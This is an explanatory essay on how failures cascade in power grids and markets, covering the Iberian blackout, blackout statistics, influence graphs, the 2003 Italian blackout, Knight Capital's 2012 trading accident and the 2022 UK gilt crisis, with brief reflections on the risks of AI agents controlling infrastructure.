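The Spanish government and Red Eléctrica mainly blamed conventional power stations for failing to control voltage in their June 2025 reports, according to Goggin (2025), in *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*. The panel's findings partly support this. Several large generators met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for missing them.

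EPRI's review, which drew on the panel's earlier factual report, presents the power companies' side of the case. Red Eléctrica had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units for that day than for any earlier day in 2025. One unit had become unavailable the evening before, and nobody had replaced it. In recordings that Endesa supplied, the operator's staff discussed a shortage of such plants in the south. EPRI also questions whether the targets accounted for the technical limits of individual plants, especially nuclear ones.

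These accounts are compatible, because few stations were controlling the voltage and some of them did less than the rules required. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but the panel's mandate did not include deciding who should have provided it. In April 2026, Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, opened investigations into Red Eléctrica for suspected "very serious" breaches and into the large power companies for "serious" ones. Bialek, writing in August, knew of no results from these investigations.

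Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported that the blackout also added to a political argument over Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. In the critics' favour, most of the plants that disconnected early were solar or wind, and renewables had displaced stations that control voltage. But the electronics in solar and wind plants can control voltage too, and Spanish rules did not require them to. Portugal does require this of renewable plants above 1 MW, and none of its generators disconnected until the surge from Spain arrived. The panel found that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

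UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) partly blames slow regulation, saying that Red Eléctrica had already identified the problem and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules. The most convincing conclusion seems to be Bialek's, that Spain added renewables faster than it adapted the way it ran the grid. In October 2025 Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage.

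### What the settings could have revealed

Anyone who asked for the right files could have found some of these couplings. In Virginia, the counting rule and the reconnection sequence were enough to reveal them. In Spain, the rules themselves permitted voltages at which plants could disconnect, and each large plant's actual settings were on record or could be checked on site. There had been warnings too. EPRI notes that excessive voltage had often disconnected generators and customers in Spain before, including some customers that same morning. The panel now recommends that grid operators verify protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even when nothing else goes wrong.

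Rooftop solar is harder because it consists of so many separate devices. After a national blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid's owner went door to door collecting records from thousands of inverters.

Other couplings don't appear in any list of settings. A plant's file gives the voltage at which it disconnects, but it doesn't show that an attempt to stop an oscillation will bring the grid closer to that voltage, or that the loss of one group of data centres will disconnect another. Engineers have to simulate the grid with the settings included to find these effects. EPRI notes that the usual tools simulate only physical faults, such as the loss of a line, and suggests that engineers also introduce artificial oscillations.

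Such a simulation is only as accurate as its data, and eleven months of investigation did not supply all of it. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 928 MW step disconnected. Owners of plants that had disconnected before the blackout said they had no fault recordings, according to passages of the final report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Settings also go out of date, so in its May 2026 alert NERC asks planners to review a data centre again whenever its owner changes the electrical settings or puts the site to a very different use, such as converting it from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

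## What records of many blackouts show about how failures spread

Investigators study a blackout closely when it is very large or unusual, so inquiries like those into Texas and Iberia can't show how often an ordinary fault spreads. To learn this, researchers have used records of hundreds of blackouts and thousands of line outages, along with simulations of failures that have not happened.

### Why the average blackout is a poor guide

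North American utilities must report large blackouts, such as those that cut off more than 50,000 customers for an hour or longer. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) analysed 427 blackouts from 1984 to 1998. Large blackouts were rarer than small ones, but far more common than they would be if power lines failed independently. Weather contributed to about half of the blackouts, and the size distribution looked the same without those.

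*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) extended the data to 2006 and analysed the western grid separately. On the western grid, the probability that a blackout exceeds a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, so blackouts above 2,000 MW are about half as common as those above 1,000 MW. This relationship is a power law, and a distribution that falls off this slowly is called heavy-tailed. The fit was poor for power lost on the eastern grid, which the paper attributes to too few large blackouts in the data.

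The western figures imply that in 200 years there would be about 441 blackouts above 500 MW, 243 above 1,000 MW and 18 above 10,000 MW. That is one blackout above 10,000 MW about every 11 years. An analyst who knew only the figures for 500 and 1,000 MW, and assumed that the probability kept falling by the same fraction with every further 500 MW, would expect one that large once in nearly 40,000 years.

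A heavy tail also makes averages from short records misleading. Carreras and colleagues drew 200,000 blackouts at random from a curve fitted to the western data and found an average size of about 1,500 MW. The western grid has only about five blackouts of 100 MW or more a year, and the average for a single year was below 1,000 MW in two-thirds of cases and within 500 MW of the true average in only 15%. Even a ten-year average was within 500 MW only about half the time. A short record usually makes the grid look safer than it is, because it is unlikely to include the rare blackouts that account for much of the true average.

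Longer records help, but the average still depends on the largest blackout in them. The largest in the western data was 30,390 MW, while losing the entire western grid would be a loss of about 150,000 MW. One such loss would raise the average of the 111 recorded blackouts from about 1,500 MW to about 2,800 MW. The estimated risk (probability multiplied by cost) also depends heavily on the largest blackouts. Blackouts above 1,000 MW carried nearly three times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW if cost rises in proportion to the power lost, and more than ten times if it rises faster.

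Carreras and colleagues therefore advise against using average blackout size. They suggest measuring how often outages start and how strongly they propagate, since a large utility can estimate average propagation from one year of data. This advice seems sensible for a grid whose propagation ratio is well below 1.

The reason for the heavy tail is less clear. The 2004 paper suggests that grids move closer to their limits as demand grows, until a blackout prompts upgrades and the process starts again. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, and their standard example is a sandpile where added grains occasionally set off an avalanche. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* (2005), Weron and Simonsen questioned this explanation because blackouts varied with the season and the gaps between them were not distributed as the theory seemed to require. Carreras and colleagues replied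 in 2016 that the gaps are consistent with random triggers whose rate changes slowly, and that the gaps can't settle the question in any case. The records show a heavy tail whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters for prevention, because some measures that prevent small blackouts may eventually make large ones more likely.

### Failures that do not follow the wires

The next line to fail in a cascade may be far from the last one, because a failed line's current shifts to every parallel path. In the blackout of 2 July 1996 in the western United States, the failures jumped hundreds of kilometres at several points. A diagram of which lines connect to which is therefore a poor guide to what will fail next.

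Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, drew a different map, in which an arrow from line i to line j means that an outage of j tends to follow an outage of i. They estimated it from many sequences of outages:

1. They divided each cascade into generations. The initial outages form the first generation, and a gap of at least 30 seconds starts a new one.
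2. For each line i, they calculated λᵢ, the average number of outages that it causes in the next generation. If two lines fail together and three more follow, each of the two gets credit for 1.5. This is the propagation ratio for a single line.
3. They calculated gᵢⱼ, the share of the outages following i that affect line j.
4. They assumed that the number of outages following i has a Poisson distribution. The probability that an outage of i leads to an outage of j in the next generation is then 1 − exp(−λᵢgᵢⱼ).

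The paper's main example used only simulated data. The simulations started from a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers, and removed each of the 4,191,960 possible pairs in turn. Only 3,170 pairs (0.08%) caused any further outage. The resulting influence graph looked very different from the grid's wiring. Most components caused no further outages, while a few caused many.

They then doubled the capacity of the ten lines the graph identified as most critical and simulated every pair again. Cascades of 50 or more outages became 94% rarer, although the average propagation ratio fell only from 0.92 to 0.79. They also tried upgrading ten lines from a conventional ranking, which orders lines by how much their outage loads the rest of the grid. In 614 severe cases, upgrading those lines reduced the average number of further outages from 55.8 to 42.5, whereas upgrading the influence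 graph's ten reduced it to 14.1.

A wiring diagram can therefore list every wire correctly and still omit many of the couplings through which failures spread. Grid engineers know this, so they calculate power flows. But an AI agent that relied on the diagram to determine what a switch could affect would underestimate how far the effects could spread.

In *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data*, Zhou, Dobson and colleagues (2019) later built such a graph from real outages. They used 14 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a utility in the north-western United States, and grouped the 9,741 line outages into 6,687 cascades. They treated lines that failed within the same minute as a single state, so they didn't have to guess which of those lines caused the next outage.

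In these records, only 13% of cascades went beyond the initial outages, but the probability of continuing rose to 31% after the next generation, then to 44%, 61% and 73%, and mostly stayed between 70% and 80% for the next few generations. About one cascade in 450 reached ten generations, or roughly 15 in 14 years. If the probability of continuing had stayed at 13%, only about one in 94 million would have done so. Small faults make up nearly all the data, so a ratio estimated mostly from them would have been badly wrong for the long cascades, which matter most.

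Zhou and colleagues calculated that making ten critical lines 80% less likely to fail during a cascade would make cascades of ten or more generations 45% less frequent, compared with 11% for ten random lines. None of the critical lines was among the ten that most often failed first. An operator who upgraded only the lines with the most faults would have fewer cascades, but each would be just as likely to become large.

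The 45% figure is less certain than the Polish result because it comes from the influence graph, not from a new simulation of the grid. If a storm knocks out two lines within an hour, the second outage may look like a consequence of the first in the graph, and strengthening one line would then do less than the graph suggests. The researchers estimate that about 6% of the outages they grouped into cascades were independent, and they correct for this. They also treat the grid as unchanged for 14 years, and their model gives no useful estimate for a transition that never appeared in the data.

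### Whether coupling makes networks more fragile

Power grids increasingly depend on communication networks, which themselves need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents a well-known model of this mutual dependence. In the model, every node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected part of its own network.

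In this model, when some power nodes fail, their communication partners fail too, which may split the communication network into pieces. Every node outside the largest piece then fails and disables its own power partner, and the cycle repeats. Beyond a critical amount of initial damage, both networks collapse abruptly, whereas a single network would break up gradually. Networks with a few highly connected hubs usually withstand random failures well, but they are especially fragile in the model.

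Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They removed 5% of the nodes in a model of the Polish grid and varied the share of nodes with a link to a communication network. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, more links always made the grid more fragile. The team then tried three versions that calculated how power flows shift after a failure:

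| Version | What happens when one network fails locally | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication nodes have backup power and keep working | Grid becomes more robust |
| Non-ideal | Communication nodes may fail when their area loses power | Grid becomes more robust |
| Vulnerable | Power nodes shut down as soon as their communication node fails | Grid becomes less robust |

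In all three versions, the communication network lets a control centre see overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines fail. The 2010 model has no such control, so coupling can only do harm in it. The vulnerable version has this control too, but it assumes that a power node stops working when it loses contact, and that assumption reverses the result. In the other two versions, the node keeps running but the control centre can't reach it. Korkali and colleagues consider the immediate shutdown unrealistic, because grid designers fit backup batteries and try to prevent failures from crossing between the networks.

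More realistic physics can make a grid look more fragile. In the same study, the Polish grid without any communication network was much more fragile when the simulation included power flows than when failures just spread between neighbours. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* describes a third model, in which a few links between two networks made large cascades in either network up to 70% less likely, because each could absorb some of the other's excess load. Further links made large cascades more likely again, and added capacity that could feed larger cascades across both networks.

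### What happened in Italy in 2003

Supporters of the Buldyrev model often cite the blackout that affected almost all of Italy on 28 September 2003. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with the same title as the original Buldyrev paper, attributes the blackout to the coupling between the power and communication networks. *Multilayer Network Science* (2024) still presents the blackout as a cascade between a power network and an internet network.

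The official inquiry's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes a different sequence. It was published by UCTE, then the association of continental European grid operators. At 3:01 a.m. a Swiss power line arced to a tree and disconnected. Attempts to reconnect it failed because the electrical angle between its two ends was too large. A second line took over much of its load but could carry it for only about 15 minutes, and the operators did not know about this limit. Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss control centre phoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 MW less. Italy did so within ten minutes, but this was not enough. At 3:25 the second line also arced to a tree, probably because the heat had made it sag. The remaining lines into Italy disconnected about 12 seconds later, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half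 minutes after that.

UCTE lists the main reasons as the failed reconnection, the slow and inadequate response, electrical instability, and the maintenance of trees near the lines, and does not include a failure of the communication network. The power cut may well have disabled communication equipment, but the Buldyrev model also requires those failures to cause more power failures, and UCTE's explanation accounts for the collapse without that step. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) also attributes the blackout to interdependency, but its analysis found the real Italian network robust to total failure, though with some very vulnerable parts.

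The blackout therefore only weakly supports the model. Buldyrev himself co-wrote the review by Valdez and colleagues that cautions against using such models for prediction. The blackout is better evidence that safety can depend on time in an undeclared way, since the operators had only 15 minutes and did not know it.

### Too many combinations to test

According to UCTE, the grid complied with the N-1 rule just before the first line failed, meaning that it could survive the loss of any one of its N components. The rule also requires operators to respond to such a loss by returning the grid as soon as possible to a state in which it could survive another.

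In this case, compliance with the N-1 rule depended on action in another country. Italian storage plants were using about 3,500 MW to pump water, and switching off the pumps would have relieved the Swiss lines. Operators considered this normal in an emergency, but they had no formal procedure or agreement for it, and the Swiss centre asked only for the 300 MW reduction. Testing compliance with the N-1 rule therefore also involves testing an assumption about what people will do and how fast.

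The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed several blackouts and found that a trivial event, such as contact with a tree, typically combined with other problems, such as equipment that was already out of service. The obvious remedy is to test combinations of failures too, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. A grid of N components has N(N − 1)/2 pairs and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples. For 10,000 components, and a computer that can simulate 1,000 cases a second:

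| Simultaneous failures | Combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | about 50 million | 14 hours |
| 3 | about 167 billion | 5 years |
| 4 | about 416 trillion | 13,000 years |

Testing all pairs of failures is feasible, as Hines and colleagues showed for a smaller grid. But the results hold only for one pattern of supply and demand, which may change within the hour. Large blackouts also often involve long sequences of rare events, many of which nobody thought to include in the tests.

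Random sampling avoids much of this work. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, simulated the grid of the United States and southern Canada in 46 snapshots from 2008 to 2013. They removed three lines at random, calculated which others would overheat, and repeated this many times. They called a line vulnerable if they were 95% confident that it overloaded in more than 0.05% of the trials. On average, only 48 of the 7,637 lines in Texas and 81 of the 20,397 in the western grid were vulnerable in each snapshot.

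Large cascades were more likely when the initial failures were close to these vulnerable lines and to one another. In *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), the same researchers also identified groups of lines that tend to fail together. The vulnerable lines give engineers a short list to watch or strengthen, but the list changes with the state of the grid, and very few lines were on it in every snapshot. Yang and colleagues warn that strengthening the listed lines could make others vulnerable.

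The number of samples needed depends on how rare the failures to be detected are, not on the number of combinations. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen triples overloads a line, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all triples would. This bounds the probability of an overload, assuming that triples fail at random. The Texas grid has about 74 billion triples, so up to 22 million dangerous ones could remain, and someone who does not choose at random might find them.

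The bound also covers only the mechanisms in the simulation. Yang and colleagues used simplified power-flow equations that leave out changes in voltage, so their model could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout, however many samples they took.

### When a new kind of actor changes the system

Zhou and colleagues estimated the probability of a cascade of ten or more generations on the Bonneville grid to within a factor of about 1.4. This usefully bounds how often such cascades will happen if the grid keeps behaving as it did during the 14 years studied. It does not limit the size of the worst blackout, which could in principle cover the whole interconnected grid.

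If a new kind of actor changes only which lines fail first, the researchers could put the new initial outages into their model and still use the old probabilities for what follows. An actor that also responds during a cascade, for example by switching lines or disconnecting customers, changes those probabilities too, and the researchers can't estimate the new values from the old records. Data centres in Virginia had this effect when they disconnected after repeated voltage dips.

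An AI agent with control of switches would probably change both. Its actions would not be random either. Several copies of an agent following the same faulty reasoning might make the same change in neighbouring places at once. Yang and colleagues found that failures close together are more likely to cause large cascades, and random samples include few such clusters. But Korkali and colleagues' results suggest that an agent could also make a grid safer by relieving overloaded lines quickly, as long as the grid keeps working when the agent fails.

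New records would eventually replace the old ones, and agents might produce them faster than blackouts do. If an agent takes 1,000 actions without causing a cascade, its operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such actions cause one. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 actions without a cascade. An agent could perform these much faster than the decades it takes to estimate average blackout size. But the calculation assumes that actions are independent and equally likely to cause a cascade, so the count has to restart whenever someone replaces the model, gives it new permissions or substantially changes the system around it. Even a completed count would only put a bound on how often actions cause cascades, and the first cascade could still be very large.

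## Knight Capital, August 2012: an automated trader and a reused software switch

Long before anyone gave AI agents access to servers, stockbrokers let software trade without a person approving each order. On 1 August 2012 a program at the US broker Knight Capital traded 397 million shares by mistake in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Most of what outsiders know about the accident comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw points out that the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with SEC rules, not to explain why the staff acted as they did. Electronic trading had no independent accident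 investigators like those in aviation. The order is therefore much more informative about the software than about what people were thinking.

### One switch, two functions

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was to launch a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. To mark orders for the new function, the programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no switch in the software. The flag had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg.

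The new function therefore worked only on servers that no longer held the old one. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers that ran SMARS. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

Running Power Peg again need not have been expensive, because it had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg, which was no longer in use. After that change, Power Peg would not stop when an order was complete. The programmers of the new function evidently knew that the flag had an older meaning, since they planned to delete the old code, but there is no sign that anyone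 knew about the missing counter. Testing the new function on a correctly updated server would have revealed neither problem.

### The 45 minutes

The first signs came before the market opened. Some orders for the new programme were meant for early trading, and from 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff emails about these orders that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening.

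The SEC considers this a missed chance to prevent the accident. Allspaw's general warning about hindsight applies here, because an email naming a function retired nine years earlier looks much more striking to someone who knows what happened next. One cannot judge whether the staff were careless without knowing how many similar emails they received on an ordinary day, and the SEC's order does not include that number.

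When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS. The SEC gives these totals:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Parent orders that activated the old code | 212 |
| Trades | over 4 million |
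| Shares traded | over 397 million |
| Stocks affected | 154 |
| Net holdings of shares bought | about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks |
| Net short positions (shares sold that Knight did not own) | about $3.15 billion in 74 stocks |

Knight's system made roughly 19,000 trades for each parent order, or about 1,500 a second. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. Knight's buying pushed up the prices it paid, and it then had to sell the overvalued shares for less, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). The first estimate of the loss was $440 million. Knight later put it at $461.1 million, including $457.6 million from the trading, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

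As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so it would have passed the limit almost immediately. The monitoring program did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

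### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technicians looked for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC does not explain why the technicians removed the new code, but it was probably because the trouble had started on the code's first day of use, and removing a recent change is usually the safest first response. On those seven servers, however, the new code was the only thing preventing the fault.

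Removing the new code also did not restore the earlier state. Until the installation began on 27 July, all eight servers held the old code, but it did no harm because Knight no longer sent orders that activated it. When the technicians put the old software back, orders with the flag were still arriving, a combination Knight had apparently never run since it moved the counter. To restore the earlier state, they would have had to stop those orders as well.

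The millions of trades came from one repeating fault, and no trade caused the next, so they were not a cascade. The attempted repair did create one, because people responding to the failure of one server made seven more fail. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share reaching the old code rose from one in eight to all of them. The SEC's order does not give the time of the repair or the number of orders that arrived afterwards, so we cannot calculate how much of the loss the repair caused.

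The technicians needed to know that the servers differed to repair SMARS, but they could have stopped the losses without knowing this by disconnecting all eight. Knight had no guidance on when to do that, and disconnecting the servers would have disrupted service to customers who relied on the firm to trade for them. Knight did ask its market-making clients that morning to send their orders for listed shares elsewhere, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*.

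### Why the trades stood

A share trade binds both sides once an exchange has matched their orders. In 2012 the shares and money changed hands three business days later, but neither side could back out in the meantime. Cancelling a trade takes the shares back from a buyer who may already have resold them, or who bought them to offset another risk. Several firms raised this concern when the SEC (2010) was considering new cancellation rules, and suggested correcting the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it.

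The SEC was changing the rules for cancelling trades because of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Exchanges had cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones, but they chose that threshold after the event, so traders were unsure which trades would stand. The new rules set thresholds in advance. If an error affected 20 or more stocks, exchanges would generally cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price. Exchanges kept some discretion when their own systems malfunctioned, but not when a customer's did.

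These rules were a trial due to end on 31 July 2012, the day before Knight's accident. NYSE had applied to extend the trial, and the SEC's notice of the extension, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2012), is dated 1 August. Without the extension, NYSE would have had more freedom to cancel Knight's trades.

NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to The Trade. It cancelled trades in Wizzard Software at $4.68 or more. The stock had closed at $3.50 the day before and briefly traded above $14. Knight asked the SEC for an exemption but did not get one. Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, said he respected the decision but "would have liked to see more flexibility", according to an Associated Press report in the Lincoln Daily News (2012). The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, saw no good reason to "socialize the losses",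 according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

A decade before the 2012 failure, officials cancelled trades after Knight sold a million of its own shares by mistake, according to a Bloomberg article cited by the blog It's a Weird Weird Weird World (2012). Whether a mistaken trade is irreversible therefore depends partly on policy. The stricter policy of letting such trades stand generally seems right to me, because it is fair to the other traders, who had done nothing wrong, and gives brokers a stronger reason to control their own software.

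Since Knight could not cancel the trades, it had to make opposite ones, selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold short. For each one, it had to find a willing buyer or seller and accept the price available. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced the next day that it had closed the entire position. Closing the position made the loss final. The loss was more than seven times the firm's pre-tax profit for the first half of the year, and in its quarterly report Knight Capital Group acknowledged substantial doubt about its survival. On 6 August it raised $400 million by selling investors preferred stock convertible into about 73% of its shares. It merged with Getco, another trading firm, the following July.

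### Limits that work without a diagnosis

The most relevant rule, in effect since July 2011, was the SEC's requirement that brokers have controls to block orders beyond a preset capital limit and orders that look like duplicates. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC announced as its first case under this rule.

Knight had tried to comply, largely by compiling an inventory of its existing controls. The inventory left out important trading desks, and reviewers spent much of their time correcting it and never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data in live trading, and Knight responded with fixes for that particular problem.

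An enforced capital limit would have limited the loss even if nobody knew about the flag. If SMARS had been set to stop automatically once its unwanted positions reached $100 million, it would have stopped after about 40 seconds at the average pace. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final positions, and at that rate the loss would have been about $7 million. This estimate assumes a steady pace and an up-to-date count of the positions, and Knight's monitoring program could not provide such a count that morning. The limit would also have to be high enough not to interrupt normal business.

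Price limits would have helped less. Earlier in 2012, the SEC had approved price bands that block trades too far from a stock's price over the previous five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the width as 5% for the largest stocks and 10% for others, doubled at the opening and close. Most of the 154 stocks did not move that far, and a price band does not limit how many shares a broken program can buy within it.

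Several price controls were also weakest at the market open, when Knight's trouble began. Circuit breakers, which paused trading in a stock after a sharp move, did not yet apply. Knight's own cap on order prices did not cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. Allowing larger moves at the opening makes sense because prices have to adjust to overnight news, but that is also when newly installed software first handles a full load of orders. Circuit breakers eventually halted at least six stocks that morning, according to FA Magazine's *Knight market making unit had technical issue in early swings*.

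After the accident, the industry proposed "kill switches" that would let exchanges cut off a malfunctioning broker. The SEC also sped up work on binding rules for exchanges' own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Knight losses spur tighter automated trading rules* (2012), though its proposal would not have covered most brokers. The SEC's case against Knight showed what controls it expected of brokers. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists several, including one that halts a system in response to its own aberrant behaviour. An automatic halt has an advantage over a manual kill switch, since Knight's orders continued for 45 minutes even though senior staff saw the position growing.

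### Fixed rules and chosen actions

SMARS followed fixed rules rather than choosing its actions as an AI agent does. It repeated a single mistake, which a simple comparison of incoming and outgoing orders would have caught. An agent might detect that it had made thousands of trades for one order and stop, but it might also make a series of different mistakes, which a check for duplicates would miss.

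The technicians resemble an AI agent more closely than the router does. They had to diagnose a live system from incomplete evidence, and they chose a repair that would have been sensible if their diagnosis had been right. An agent with the same evidence could easily choose the same repair and apply it to all seven servers before a colleague had time to object.

Capital limits are harder to apply outside finance. Every trade has a price, so a computer can add up a firm's exposure and stop trading at a set limit. There is no comparable total for deleted storage volumes, and the first deletion may do all the damage, so protection against agents' mistakes relies more on delays and narrow permissions.

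## The UK government bond crisis of 2022 and the stress tests around it

In September 2022, falling prices forced the funds at the centre of the UK bond crisis to sell government bonds, and their sales pushed prices down further, which forced more sales. Unlike Knight Capital, which lost money on its own mistaken trades, these funds had made no such mistake. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds. Four years earlier it had tested how pension schemes would cope with a sudden rise in interest rates, and the results had been reassuring.

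### How a rise in yields forces sales

A gilt is a UK government bond. Its yield is the annual return that a buyer gets at the current price, so when the price falls, the yield rises. Traders measure yields in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. A rise of 100 basis points in the yield of a 20-year gilt lowers its price by roughly 20%, according to Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*

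Many UK pension schemes promise their members a set income. A scheme that owes £100 in 20 years' time needs about £55 today if it can earn 3% a year, but about £67 if it can earn only 2%. Long-dated gilts protect against this increase because they gain value when interest rates fall. But many schemes had less money than they owed and wanted to hold shares too, in the hope of closing the gap. Liability-driven investment (LDI) let them hold both. A scheme put some of its money into an LDI fund, which borrowed more and bought gilts with the total.

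The funds borrowed largely through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a fund sells gilts to a bank for cash and promises to buy them back later. The gilts are collateral, which the bank can keep if the fund doesn't pay. If their price falls, the bank makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral.

Suppose a fund has £50 from a pension scheme, borrows another £50 and buys gilts for £100. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, is 2. Yields then rise by 100 basis points and the gilts fall to £80. The fund still owes £50, so its capital falls to £30 and its leverage rises to about 2.7. To get back to 2, it can ask the scheme for £10 and use it to repay debt, or it can sell £20 of gilts and repay debt with the proceeds.

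If gilt prices fall by a fraction x, a fund with leverage L and gilts originally worth A must sell (L − 1)xA of gilts to restore its leverage. A fund with £150 of gilts and a leverage of 5 must sell £60 of gilts after a 10% fall, and a 20% fall wipes out its capital.

The pension scheme may be better off after such a rise, because the present value of the pensions it has promised often falls by more than the value of its investments. But it still has to find cash quickly.

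### Five trading days in September

On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. In a letter to Parliament, Cunliffe (2022), then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described what happened to long-dated gilts around that date:

| Date | Change in yield (basis points) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22 September | up about 20 | The Bank announces its interest rate decision |
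| Friday 23 September | up 30 | The government announces its plan |
| Monday 26 September | up about 50 | LDI managers warn of forced sales |
| Tuesday 27 September | down 20, then up 67 by evening | Several funds are close to insolvency |
| Wednesday 28 September | down more than 100 | The Bank announces purchases |

Before that week, the largest daily rise in gilt yields since 2000 had been 29 basis points. The managers' warnings on Monday implied that at least £50 billion of gilts would be sold quickly, in a market where investors had recently traded £12 billion a day. By Tuesday evening, several funds expected to owe more than they owned and to start winding up the next morning. The banks that had lent to them would then probably have sold the gilts they held as collateral.

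The pension schemes had plenty of money. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) calculated in the working paper behind their article, *Fire sales of safe assets*, that the LDI funds' debt was at most 15–20% of the combined balance sheet of the funds and the schemes. But lenders had a claim only on each fund's own assets, and a scheme often needed its trustees' approval before it could send more cash. UK life insurers had similar investments but kept the debt on their own balance sheets, and had much less trouble.

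Pooled funds, which manage money for many smaller schemes, were the slowest to raise cash. According to *Risks from leverage* (Breeden, 2022), a speech by a Bank official, they made up only 10–15% of the LDI market, and their investors typically had a week or two to pay in more money. Each investor could also hold back in the hope that the others would pay.

Hedge funds could have bought the gilts, since many had just made large profits from the rise in yields. Pinter and colleagues found signs in the trading data that the funds waited for prices to reach the bottom.

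### What the Bank bought

The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts on each of 13 working days, or £65 billion in all. The yield on the 30-year gilt fell from as high as 5.1% to under 4% on the day the Bank made the offer, according to IFR's *LDI selling forces BoE to intervene in Gilt market*. The Bank bought only at relatively low prices, and in the first six auctions it bought £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion investors offered.

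The Bank of England did not at first buy index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation. On 10 October their yields rose by about 60 basis points, although the Bank had doubled its daily purchase limit that morning. In a second letter, Cunliffe (2022) explained that dealers who buy index-linked gilts tend to sell conventional ones to limit their risk, so trouble in one market spreads to the other. The Bank began buying index-linked gilts the next day. By 14 October, when the purchases ended as planned, it had bought £12.1 billion of conventional gilts and £7.2 billion of index-linked ones, in total less than a third of the amount it had first offered to buy.

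The offer probably did more than the purchases, because investors no longer had to fear finding no buyer. It also gave the funds time. According to Breeden, they raised more than £40 billion from their investors and sold more than £30 billion of gilts during the operation.

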